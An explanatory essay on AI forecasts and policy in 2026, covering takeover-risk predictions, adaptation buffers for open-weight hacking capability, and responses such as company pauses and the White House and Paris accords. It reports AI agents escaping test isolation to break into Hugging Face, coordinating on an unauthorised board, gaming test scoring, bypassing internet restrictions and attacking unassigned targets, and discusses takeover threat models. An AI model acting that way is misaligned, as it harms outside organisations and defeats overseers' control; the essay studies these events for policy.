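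In 2026, Thickstun's *Be skeptical of OpenAI’s rogue hacker agent story* repeated the charge, using GPT-2 to question OpenAI's account of its agents' behaviour and arguing that investors who hear how dangerous AI is also hear how powerful it is. Companies do have an incentive to emphasise danger, which is a reason to want outside checks on their reports but little evidence that a particular report is false. The Decoder contrasted GPT-2 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic withheld from general release in 2026. OpenAI in 2019 had pointed mainly to what people might do with fake text, whereas Anthropic could point to thousands of security flaws that Mythos had found in operating systems and browsers, though few outsiders could examine the model.

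People who had defended AI safety against the charge also lost an argument. In January 2026 the AI 2027 team could fairly say that they had never been confident about 2027, but by November they thought 2027 was likely.

### What people predicted in autumn 2026

METR's report prompted that change. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic. If progress runs at 1.9 times its old rate, AI alone had raised the pace to roughly 1.7 times, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that even under their most aggressive August forecast, this had less than a 4% chance of happening by November. They now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning that a company would rather rely on AI alone for research than on the best human team without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance, depending on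 the author, that AI would be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

They reached these dates by several methods, which gave results from February 2027 to mid-2028. Most of the methods used data from Anthropic, including employees' guesses about their own productivity, so the agreement between methods is weaker evidence than it looks. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The analysis was published quickly, with a warning that its modelling might contain errors.

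Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from records of how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. He found that the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's systems completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than either AI 2027 or an extension of METR's trend implied. He had little comparable data from Anthropic because the company had not released it. The two sides were looking mostly at different companies, so real differences between those companies could explain at least part of their disagreement. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes as thezvi, took a position between them in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, putting the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

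The most prominent warning came from Paul Christiano, who co-invented a standard method of training chatbots, led safety work at the US government's AI agency and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November, he warned of a takeover in which AI systems would pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth. People who tried to stop them would be as powerless as someone trying to stop the US military.

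He said the chance would be "something like a coin flip" if companies built AI as quickly and easily as they could, but he hoped it was much lower because they would not. He said he had no quantitative model and that any number was a subjective opinion. In September he had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). By mid-November, Constantin (2026) reported a figure of about 10% for the coming year in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*.

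These and other claims from that autumn will be possible to check, to varying degrees.

| Who, and when in 2026 | Claim | Condition or hedge | When to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, 12 September | Within six to twelve months, large numbers of AI agents acting together could gain control of the internet | Applies only if the industry does not give safeguards more time | March to September 2027 |
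| Christiano, 9 November | "High risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" | Depends on what people do; subjective | November 2029 |
| Christiano, 9 November | "Meaningful risk even in the next six to 12 months" | Much of the risk comes later | May to November 2027 |
| AI 2027 authors, 10 November | A superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown | End of 2027 |
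| Lifland, November | "Very worried" that people might no longer control their future within 3 to 12 months | "Might"; no probability | February to November 2027 |

Christiano's wording changed even within the lectures. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reported that the following evening he spoke of "material risk even within the next six to 18 months". Other warnings from that autumn are too vague to check in this way. Geoffrey Hinton's "maybe a year", quoted by itself, gives neither an event nor a probability. The head of PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development, warned of a cyber catastrophe. That would at least have visible victims, but people would need to agree beforehand how much damage counts as a catastrophe.

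Another forecast that comes due in 2027 is Anthropic's earlier prediction that what it calls powerful AI could arrive by early that year. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, a safety researcher gave this about a 6% chance and tried to define the prediction precisely enough to test. People in AI safety have therefore not always given the earliest dates.

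### Which of these are countdowns?

The climate countdowns named a date, treated it as the last chance to act, and left out the probabilities. GPT-2's staged release had no date, and the pause letter gave only a duration. AI 2027 had a year in its title, but it stated its uncertainty and did not claim that acting after 2027 would be useless. Newspapers supplied much of the countdown framing. Amodei's claim is a conditional warning, so it would not be wrong if companies improved their safeguards and nothing happened, though it would be hard to show that the safeguards were the reason.

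Lifland's fear about the next 3 to 12 months comes closest to setting a deadline, because if people lose control they can no longer act. But "losing control" is vague. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon complained that some people use it to mean human extinction and others use it to mean a gradual loss of influence. If 2027 ends quietly, one reader could say the prediction failed, while another could say people had already lost control without noticing.

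Christiano's claims differ in that they come with odds, but the press has begun to leave the odds out. In *'Sock puppets'*, Field (2026) called the lectures a "three-year alarm bell" and described a collapsing safety timeline. A reader could take this to mean that disaster was due by 2029, a message close to "12 years to save the world".

If no takeover happened in 2027, we would learn very little about Christiano's estimate. If someone thinks the true risk of a takeover that year is equally likely to be 10% or 1%, a year without one has a 90% chance in the first case and a 99% chance in the second, so her confidence in the 10% figure should fall only from 50% to about 48%. The forecast of a superhuman researcher is much easier to test. If one forecaster gives a 60% chance that such a researcher will arrive, another gives 20%, and none arrives, someone who was equally confident in both forecasters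 should lower her confidence in the first from 50% to about 33%.

That test works only if the condition holds and outsiders can see the result. Whether a company would rather give up its human researchers than its AI depends on its internal work, and Anthropic has already withheld much of the evidence. The forecasters also want companies to slow down. If companies do, the forecast will no longer apply and no one will learn whether it was right, but critics will probably still count 2027 as a missed date.

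## Preventing dangerous AI or adapting to it

If the forecasters who expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 are right, governments have little time to decide how to divide their effort between preventing dangerous AI and limiting the damage it does. Climate advocates avoided arguing for adaptation for about fifteen years because they feared it would weaken the case for cutting emissions. Adaptation has been less of a taboo in AI safety, where researchers were openly arguing for it by 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT came out. But some of their critics have a stronger objection than the climate advocates had, which is that people cannot adapt at all to AI that outmatches them.

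### Avoiding, defending and remedying

Most policies on AI risk try to influence which systems companies build and who can use them. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argued in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that this becomes harder as more developers learn to build advanced AI, and that it blocks useful applications along with harmful ones. They urged governments to work on societal adaptation as well, meaning anything that reduces the expected harm from an AI capability, taking as given the capability and how widely it has spread.

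Their framework covers measures that avoid, defend against or remedy a harmful use. Suppose criminals use an AI service to write emails that trick hospital staff into giving away their passwords. Police could avoid some of the attacks by arresting the people who sell the service. The hospital could defend itself by requiring a physical key as well as a password, so that a stolen password alone would be useless. If criminals got in anyway and locked the patient records, staff could remedy this by restoring the records from offline backups.

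Bernardi and colleagues applied the framework to election manipulation, cyberterrorism and loss of control to AI decision-makers. They also described a cycle in which a society assesses a risk, chooses a response and carries it out. They consider a society more resilient when it can do this better.

Resilience has since become the more common word. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific review backed by many governments, uses it for a society's ability to withstand damage from general-purpose AI, recover from it and adjust afterwards. Its examples include screening orders for synthetic DNA, protocols for responding to AI-assisted cyberattacks, and media literacy programmes. The report treats resilience as one of several layers of protection, not as a replacement for making the systems themselves safe, and describes current efforts as "uneven and largely untested".

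The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave resilience a larger role in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to spread through the economy slowly, as electricity did, because organisations take years to change how they work. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that would help in many possible futures, since experts disagree about the risks. They think restricting powerful AI to a few companies makes society more fragile, because everyone's safety then depends on those companies never making a mistake. An essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free speech centre at Columbia University, adds that such controls take extraordinary effort. Nuclear nonproliferation took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, and it worked as well as it did partly because bomb makers need enriched uranium, which is hard to get.

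Slow adoption of AI is reassuring only if attackers are slow to adopt it too. A hospital may take years to replace its computers, but a criminal gang can start using a new model the day it comes out. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI companies' safety practices, writes in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* that a ransomware crew can change tactics in a week, which a hospital cannot do.

 

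### The adaptation buffer

Helen Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) proposed a way to measure how long defenders have. Toner argued that chip controls, tight security around models and built-in safeguards could not permanently keep dangerous AI from terrorists and criminals, because the cost of reaching any fixed level of performance falls quickly. She compared this to a world where making a nuclear bomb took less uranium every year. Inspectors could at first watch a few enrichment plants, but would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium.

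Toner used the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability's first appearance in the best models and its wide availability. In that time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. For example, governments could help power and water companies rework their security, or stockpile protective equipment against an engineered virus. Toner thought developers could lengthen the buffer by delaying a capability's spread for a limited time, and researchers could lengthen it by forecasting the capability earlier.

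Suppose hospitals need nine months to replace vulnerable software, and an open model makes a dangerous capability widely available four months after it first appears. If the hospitals start work when the capability first appears, they are exposed for five months. If the developer delays the open model's release by two weeks, they are exposed for four and a half. If researchers see the capability coming three months ahead and the hospitals start work then, they are exposed for two. Forecasting helps more in this example, but only if someone pays for the work when the forecast arrives, which British ministers mostly failed to do after Exercise Cygnus.

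### When an April capability reached everyone

Developers of open-weight models publish the parameters, so anyone can download, run and modify them. Closed models stay on their developers' computers. The time open models take to catch up with closed ones is therefore a rough measure of the buffer, and several groups have estimated it.

Epoch AI estimated that the gap between open and closed models has averaged four months since January 2026, or 8 points on its index of general capability, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measured only hacking skills. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* used 70 short tasks and longer simulated attacks on company networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open model released by the Chinese company Z.ai in June 2026, performed about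 as well as a closed model from four months earlier. On the simulated attacks, it got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch AI, estimates the gap from a separate cyber index.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it called the first model able to build sophisticated exploits from start to finish without help. An exploit is a program that uses a flaw in software to break into it. Adding each lag for open models to April gives the month when they should have caught up.

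| Estimate | Lag | Open models should match April's best by |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general capability | 4 months | August 2026 |
| AISI, cyber, 2026 models | 4 to 7 months | August to November 2026 |
| Barry, cyber index | 6 to 7 months | October to November 2026 |
| AISI, cyber, 2025 models | 6 to 10 months | October 2026 to February 2027 |

In July, open models were still well behind. The Decoder reported that Kimi K3, then the strongest open model at hacking, scored 32% on a test of exploit building, according to the US government's CAISI, while leading American models averaged 76.2%.

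Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that the model built working exploits in 12% of attempts in Anthropic's tests, compared with 14% for Mythos. On this measure the buffer lasted four months, the shortest of the estimates. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) also found that simple techniques bypassed the model's safeguards in 64 to 100% of simulated tests, as described in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has an interest in showing that open models are dangerous. But American government testers also put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the leading US systems, or level with those of April.

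GLM-5.3 did worse at long attacks. The security firm Irregular found that it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a similar but not identical assessment. According to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026), Irregular first saw this progression in closed models with December 2025's GPT-5.2, which suggests a lag of up to eight months. GLM-5.3 also has a longer lag on Barry's index. On the earliest predicted date, open models therefore matched April's capability in breaking into a single program, but probably not in carrying an attack through a whole network.

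Defenders did use the time. Anthropic gave Mythos only to selected organisations at first, and they found more than 10,000 flaws in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) noted a spike in published vulnerabilities after Mythos. But finding a flaw protects no one until users install the fix. In an October experiment described in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 built working exploits, for about $1,000 each, from fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. A published fix can show an attacker where the flaw is, so organisations that update slowly have a shorter buffer than the lag implies.

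In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results from a harder test. Both models broke into a well-secured simulated network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never broke in. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September, so if open models lag by four to seven months, they would gain this ability between January and April 2027. An organisation that learned of the danger from the December report would have one to four months before then.

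AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and the simulated network had no human defenders. A misconfigured router also gave the models an easier start than AISI intended, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Open models may therefore take longer to threaten a well-run company, but Britain's National Cyber Security Centre still advised organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

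### The case that nobody can adapt

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, made the strongest case against relying on adaptation in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. People usually adapt by learning from damage they survive, as South Korea did after MERS. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that an AI far more capable than people would behave well while people could still stop it and act against them only once they could not, so people would not survive the first serious failure to learn from it. They compare the problem to launching a space probe, which engineers can't bring back for repairs. On this view, no level of resilience is enough, and governments should agree to stop the development of such systems everywhere.

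People who share this fear also have a political objection. A company can fund defences against the dangers it is creating instead of slowing down, and a government can point to its resilience programme instead of restricting companies. In October 2025, for example, OpenAI announced that its foundation would commit $25 billion to curing diseases and to "AI resilience", while the company continued to build more capable models. The money may do a great deal of good, but it may also make faster development look more responsible than it is.

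Toner largely accepts the argument about takeover. She wrote that her buffers concern people who misuse AI, and that she was much less confident that adapting would help against AI more capable than the people who built it. If several new threats arrived within a few years, she thought society's chances would be poor even against misuse. She also noticed that many people who call for nonproliferation fear a takeover most, but talk about hackers and terrorists because that sounds more respectable. Their listeners then hear a demand for permanent control over who may run powerful software, and the two sides argue about misuse instead of takeover.

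Considering each danger separately settles part of the dispute. Nobody can recall GLM-5.3 from the people who have downloaded it, so prevention cannot deal with the exploits it can build, and refusing to adapt would leave hospitals exposed. Adaptation also gives some protection against AI systems that act on their own. Such a system has to get into other computers to spread, so every flaw that defenders fix closes a route for it as well as for criminals. During the July attack by OpenAI's agents, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web. But the Zero Energy result shows that this protection may be limited, because the models found ways in that nobody had planted.

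The remaining disagreement is about whether dangerous AI will fail in small ways first. If it does, people can learn from these warning shots, and adaptation could work. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that small failures come from systems too weak to hide their intentions, and that people can learn little from them about systems strong enough to do so. The evidence so far comes only from the weaker systems, so it can't resolve the disagreement.

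### Does resilience crowd out prevention?

Experiments on climate messages found little sign that learning about adaptation weakens support for emissions cuts, but they tested ordinary readers, whereas the fear about AI is mostly about how companies and ministers will respond. Showing that resilience work had displaced prevention would require an example of a government or funder that reduced its prevention work and gave resilience as the reason.

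A case from American policy does not fit that pattern. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report safety tests and also set up rules for screening synthetic DNA. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, ending its support for both kinds of work. This is a single case, and the change of president explains it better than any contest between prevention and adaptation. The OpenAI announcement doesn't show displacement either, since nobody knows what the company would have done without a resilience programme.

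Prevention and adaptation also depend on each other more than in climate policy. A town can build a sea wall whether or not anyone cuts emissions, but defenders got their four months in 2026 largely because Anthropic restricted access to Mythos. Z.ai added a little more time by holding back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports. A pause in frontier development would delay the start of the next buffer, but it would not lengthen the buffer for a capability that already exists, because open developers would keep catching up.

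### Planning for an AI emergency

Some of this work borrows directly from public health. Toner suggests defending against engineered viruses with ordinary pandemic preparedness measures, such as stockpiles of protective equipment, better disease monitoring and vaccines that work against many viruses. Others have copied how governments organise for an outbreak.

Akash Wasil, an AI policy researcher, made the comparison in *Not Just (Computer) Viruses*, written for Georgetown Security Studies Review while Biden's order was in force. The order required agencies to test models for dangerous abilities but did not specify what the government should do if a test found one, so officials would have to invent a response in a hurry. The vaccine advisers of 1976 left a similar gap when nobody answered Russell Alexander's question about what would make them change course.

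Wasil looked for a remedy in the law that created a White House office for pandemic preparedness after COVID-19. He thought an AI version could take over several of that office's duties:

- assessing threats that no other agency covers
- settling in advance which agency does what
- advising on cooperation with other countries
- running drills
- reporting directly to the president

In one of his proposed drills, a whistleblower reveals a technique that lets a model already in use design a new biological weapon, and officials have a short time to act before the technique spreads. In another, an AI system starts to automate AI research and quickly produces systems that existing safeguards can't contain.

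He also listed ways the comparison fails. Scientists understand viruses much better than the inner workings of AI models, and many of the AI systems that worry experts most do not exist yet. Governments already regulate dangerous biological research, whereas private companies build the most powerful AI. Every pandemic involves a biological agent, but an AI emergency could be a terrorist with a new weapon, a foreign rival's unsafe system or a model that has escaped control.

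AI emergencies could take so many forms that planners can easily rehearse for the wrong one, as Britain did when it planned for flu before Covid-19. They can reduce this risk by practising decisions that most AI emergencies would require, such as who can order a company to shut down a model, how quickly the company must comply, and what happens if copies are already running elsewhere. Drills also have to lead to funded changes, which Britain's Cygnus flu exercise mostly failed to do.

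## The AI incidents of 2026 and the response to them

Early in 2026, one of the most safety-minded AI companies loosened its own rules. In July, AI agents broke into a company that nobody had asked them to attack. They did limited damage, but the attack pointed to a larger danger, so it fits the description of a warning shot. Within four months, company heads, the White House and several other governments had responded with pauses, promises or agreements.

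### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind what the models could do. On 24 February 2026 the company replaced the policy with a version built around published safety plans and risk reports. As the newsletter Transformer explained in *The end of voluntary pauses*, Anthropic would no longer pause under the new rules if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

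The company reasoned that if it stopped alone, less careful rivals would keep going and set the pace, which could leave the world less safe. It had also hoped that governments would turn company policies like its own into rules for everyone, but the US government had not.

The argument about rivals has some merit. If a company is six months ahead and stops for six months, it loses its lead, and the most advanced model may then be a rival's, with that rival's safeguards. But a promise that holds only while a company is comfortably ahead gives no protection in a close race, when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. Anthropic also judges for itself how large its lead is.

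### The break-in at Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of its agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks using software tools. The agents were supposed to be isolated from the outside world, but they got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not conclude until 20 July, nine days after the attack began, that its own agents had probably carried it out.

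METR reported on 26 August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test would score them, not to steal the answers.

On 30 July Anthropic also announced that three of its models had breached three real organisations during tests that staff had misconfigured, some as early as April. One of the models, Mythos 5, made a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, and OpenAI reported that its agents had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI also reported that on 20 September an agent in training had bypassed restrictions on its internet access and consulted an outside chatbot.

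Outsiders learned of most of these events from the companies responsible. The April breaches became public about three months after they happened, and until then nobody outside Anthropic could have learned from them.

### Poor security or lost control

These incidents can be read as showing little more than bad engineering. OpenAI had told the agents to hack, and they did. Anthropic itself blamed misconfigured tests. On this view, a company that isolated its tests properly would have had no incident, and talk of rogue AI makes the product look impressive. Thickstun, who doubted OpenAI's account of its agents, made a related point about how investors interpret a company's claim that its models are dangerous.

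Fixing the security failures would have prevented the harm, but those failures explain only how OpenAI's agents got out, not why hundreds of them worked together on a target outside the limits of their task. Companies isolate such tests because they cannot yet rely on a model to respect its limits on its own.

Better evidence comes from tests that involved no real security lapse. In September The Next Web reported that AISI had tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in a full simulation, with its safeguards against hacking switched off. The model attacked targets outside its assignment without being asked in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. One would not expect this increase if careless staff were the only problem.

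METR's finding about the scoring suggests that the agents pursued a good result on their test by means their makers had ruled out, so the incidents were a warning about control as well as security. The incidents were a long way from the takeover that Geoffrey Hinton and Paul Christiano warned of that autumn, and they don't show that the agents had a lasting goal of their own or would have resisted a shutdown.

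### What the companies did

By 28 July, 1,134 people had already signed "Pacing the Frontier", a public statement by employees of frontier AI companies, according to a copy of the signatory list (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). Nearly a quarter (267) signed anonymously, which suggests that some worried about how their employers or colleagues would react.

OpenAI made the first large cuts to its own work. In August it paused some reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks, and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic halted outside hacking tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It did so six months after giving up its general promise to pause, though that promise would have mattered more if Anthropic had not wanted to stop.

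On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed three steps:

- companies should let outside evaluators work inside them
- the industry should coordinate how fast it moves
- governments should cooperate worldwide

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing and said OpenAI would match that commitment. Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was right. Mark Zuckerberg, however, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns.

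The second step is the hard one because a company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals, the same reason Anthropic gave in February. Admitting an evaluator doesn't put a company at that disadvantage.

Later that month OpenAI went further and announced that it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards. The Press Trust of India linked the pause to the agent that had consulted a chatbot, but the Associated Press linked it to the probing of government sites. On 28 September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

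These were costly decisions for a company with strong reasons to release its product. But only OpenAI could judge whether it had become confident enough to resume, and nobody else could hold it to the pause.

### The White House accord

The US government had begun to respond before July. On 2 June President Trump ordered a voluntary scheme under which officials could examine frontier models before release, apparently because of the models' hacking ability, according to *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring. The government kept the details confidential, and on 9 September a coalition of advocates wrote to Trump asking him to publish them. ARI (2026), a group that campaigns for responsible AI policy, posted the letter.

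On 29 September Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The conservative news site behind The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduced most of the text. Each company promised four layers of control:

1. Controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. The signatories specifically promised that their models would not hack or access systems "in unintended ways".
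2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that checks them again.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems.

The accord has no legal force, and Trump described it as self-policing. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms for Axios as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The signatories acknowledged, however, that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

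The external auditor is the most useful part of the accord and the least finished. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the companies did not agree on a common auditor or a single way of testing. One company might count its controls as working if a model stays within its permitted systems in 999 of 1,000 trials, while another might accept 95 of 100. Each company's auditor could then truthfully report that the controls were operating as intended. The companies promised to meet and set standards, so this gap may close, but they would be writing the standards for their own audits.

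The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) had pointed out a similar difficulty in June, in a critique of OpenAI's proposal for a federal law. It argued that some of the duties the proposal listed, including third-party audits, depended on earlier steps that the proposal did not state. For audits, someone first has to write the test that the auditor will use.

Companies could still face consequences for breaking the accord. American law forbids companies to deceive the public, so the Federal Trade Commission might act against a company that advertised audits and never held them. Londono (2026), writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, called the commitment a positive step in many ways but thought it left other questions about frontier AI unanswered.

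Five days after the signing, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials to coordinate federal policy. It is to consult companies, consumers, religious organisations and others, and to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days. It adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*, Semafor).

### Agreements between governments

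In September, twenty countries, including Canada, Germany, South Africa and Turkey, issued a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They noted that AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards and gained access to real-world systems. *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that they wanted UN members to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when AI crossed certain capability thresholds. That week, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

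He was more open to talks with China. After he met President Xi Jinping, the US announced on 25 September that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. Washington calls it the Super Intelligence Dialogue and Beijing calls it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. The channel could help if an AI agent from one country broke into systems in the other, because officials could quickly explain that no government had ordered the attack. But neither side accepted a limit on what its companies build, and neither is required to respond when the other uses the channel.

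The broadest text was the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). President Emmanuel Macron gathered about 50 leaders, executives and researchers on 9 November, many of them by video, and several signed it. The signatories promised to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publish the results that are not sensitive. They accepted responsibility according to their role, and developers promised to have ways of shutting down their models, including during training and internal use. The signatories also promised to share warnings about serious incidents and to give whistleblowers safe channels.

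Accounts differ on who signed. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries, among them France, Britain, Canada and Japan, and nine companies. Stanciuc's article in The Next Web, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026), counts six countries and ten companies. Both lists include OpenAI and Hugging Face, whose systems OpenAI's agents had attacked four months earlier. The US, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US treasury secretary took part in the meeting.

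Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed both the accord, which promises external audits, and the Paris text, which promises to write shared tests. The American companies have no shared tests for their audits, and most of the companies that would have to pass the Paris tests did not sign the Paris text.

The commitments are also loose. The French presidency gave no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the declaration lacked teeth, and Stanciuc noted that the signatories had set no shared limits on risk. In Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies had at least promised to define their own limits and not to develop or release a model that exceeded them. On limits, the governments and companies in Paris went no further than others had before the incidents. They did commit to reporting incidents, but postponed deciding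 "whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

### Laws already on the books

Two American states had gone further before any agent attacked Hugging Face. California's law on frontier AI took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers only 72 hours to report incidents.

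These laws bind companies but fit the incidents of 2026 badly. California requires companies to report a loss of control if it causes death or injury, and the break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody. Rules that depend on injuries will miss many warning shots. Companies must also report a model that deceives its developers in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk, but this standard leaves room for judgement. The California legislature also dropped a requirement for outside audits before it passed the law.

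### Were the proposals ready before July?

South Korea could fix its testing law within months of the MERS outbreak because specialists had an American law to copy. If prepared proposals matter as much for AI, we would expect most of the measures that companies and governments adopted after July to have existed beforehand as proposals.

| Response in 2026 | Does it bind? | Who checks? | Did the idea exist before July? |
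|---|---|---|---|
| Company pauses, August and September | No | The company itself | Yes, Anthropic promised pauses in 2023 |
| Outside evaluators inside companies, September | No | The evaluators, on terms the company accepts | Partly, outside groups had tested models since 2023 |
| Twenty-country call, September | No | Nobody yet | Yes, OpenAI's leaders proposed an international agency in 2023 |
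| US-China dialogue, September | No | The two governments | Yes, officials met on AI in Geneva in 2024 |
| White House accord, September | No | Auditors each company chooses, and its board | Yes, in company promises of 2023 and OpenAI's June proposal |
| Paris declaration, November | No | No enforcement body | Yes, the signatories cite earlier agreements |
| California law, in force since January | Yes | State attorney general | Yes |

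Nearly every row passes the test. The accord has a clear precedent in the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* of 2023, in which companies promised President Biden to test models internally and externally before release. The June proposal, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), came out six weeks before the break-in. SecurityWeek reported that at the G7 summit in France that month, Altman called for an international forum on AI guardrails and said that safety should not be left to technology companies. Leaders there also discussed sharing information about incidents, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

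This is weaker evidence than it looks, because people have proposed so many AI policies since 2023 that almost anything a government adopted would have had a precedent. We can learn more from the proposals that leaders passed over, and plenty of those were also ready when the White House chose voluntary promises. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had drafted *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which would halt dangerous advances while leaving people free to use existing safe systems. The signatories of the 2023 pause letter had asked governments to impose a moratorium if companies would not stop. OpenAI had proposed a federal law, and in September it called again for mandatory national rules.

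Having a proposal ready therefore seems to have been necessary but far from sufficient. Leaders chose, from many prepared ideas, those that companies would accept without a fight and that no government had to enforce. South Korea's emergency testing rule also suited the test makers who had to act on it, because it gave them faster approval. A binding limit on AI development would cost companies money, and a country that adopted one might lose its lead over rivals, so supporters need more than a ready proposal.

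The incidents did change some of what companies promised. In 2023 companies focused on testing models before release. The accord's signatories promised to watch for unintended hacking during training, and the Paris signatories extended shutdown mechanisms to internal use. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face during a test, so the 2023 promises would have applied too late to stop them.

### Public opinion and the position in December

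Most Americans wanted AI safety rules well before July. In a Gallup survey in spring 2025, 80% of adults said the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly. The Pew Research Center found the same year that 50% of adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and 10% were more excited than concerned.

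Support was already that high, so the incidents can't have created the demand for rules, and more concern among voters would not necessarily produce a law. Most people who favour AI rules may care more about prices or health care when they vote. What changed between July and November was that presidents, prime ministers and chief executives spent time on the subject, and fiercely competing executives agreed in public that there was a problem.

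By December 2026 that attention had produced many promises but few binding obligations. The Paris declaration was still open to new signatures, as BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* noted, but it had no clear means of enforcement. Prime Minister Andy Burnham planned to make AI a top priority when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. The Super Intelligence Force's report was due around the start of February.

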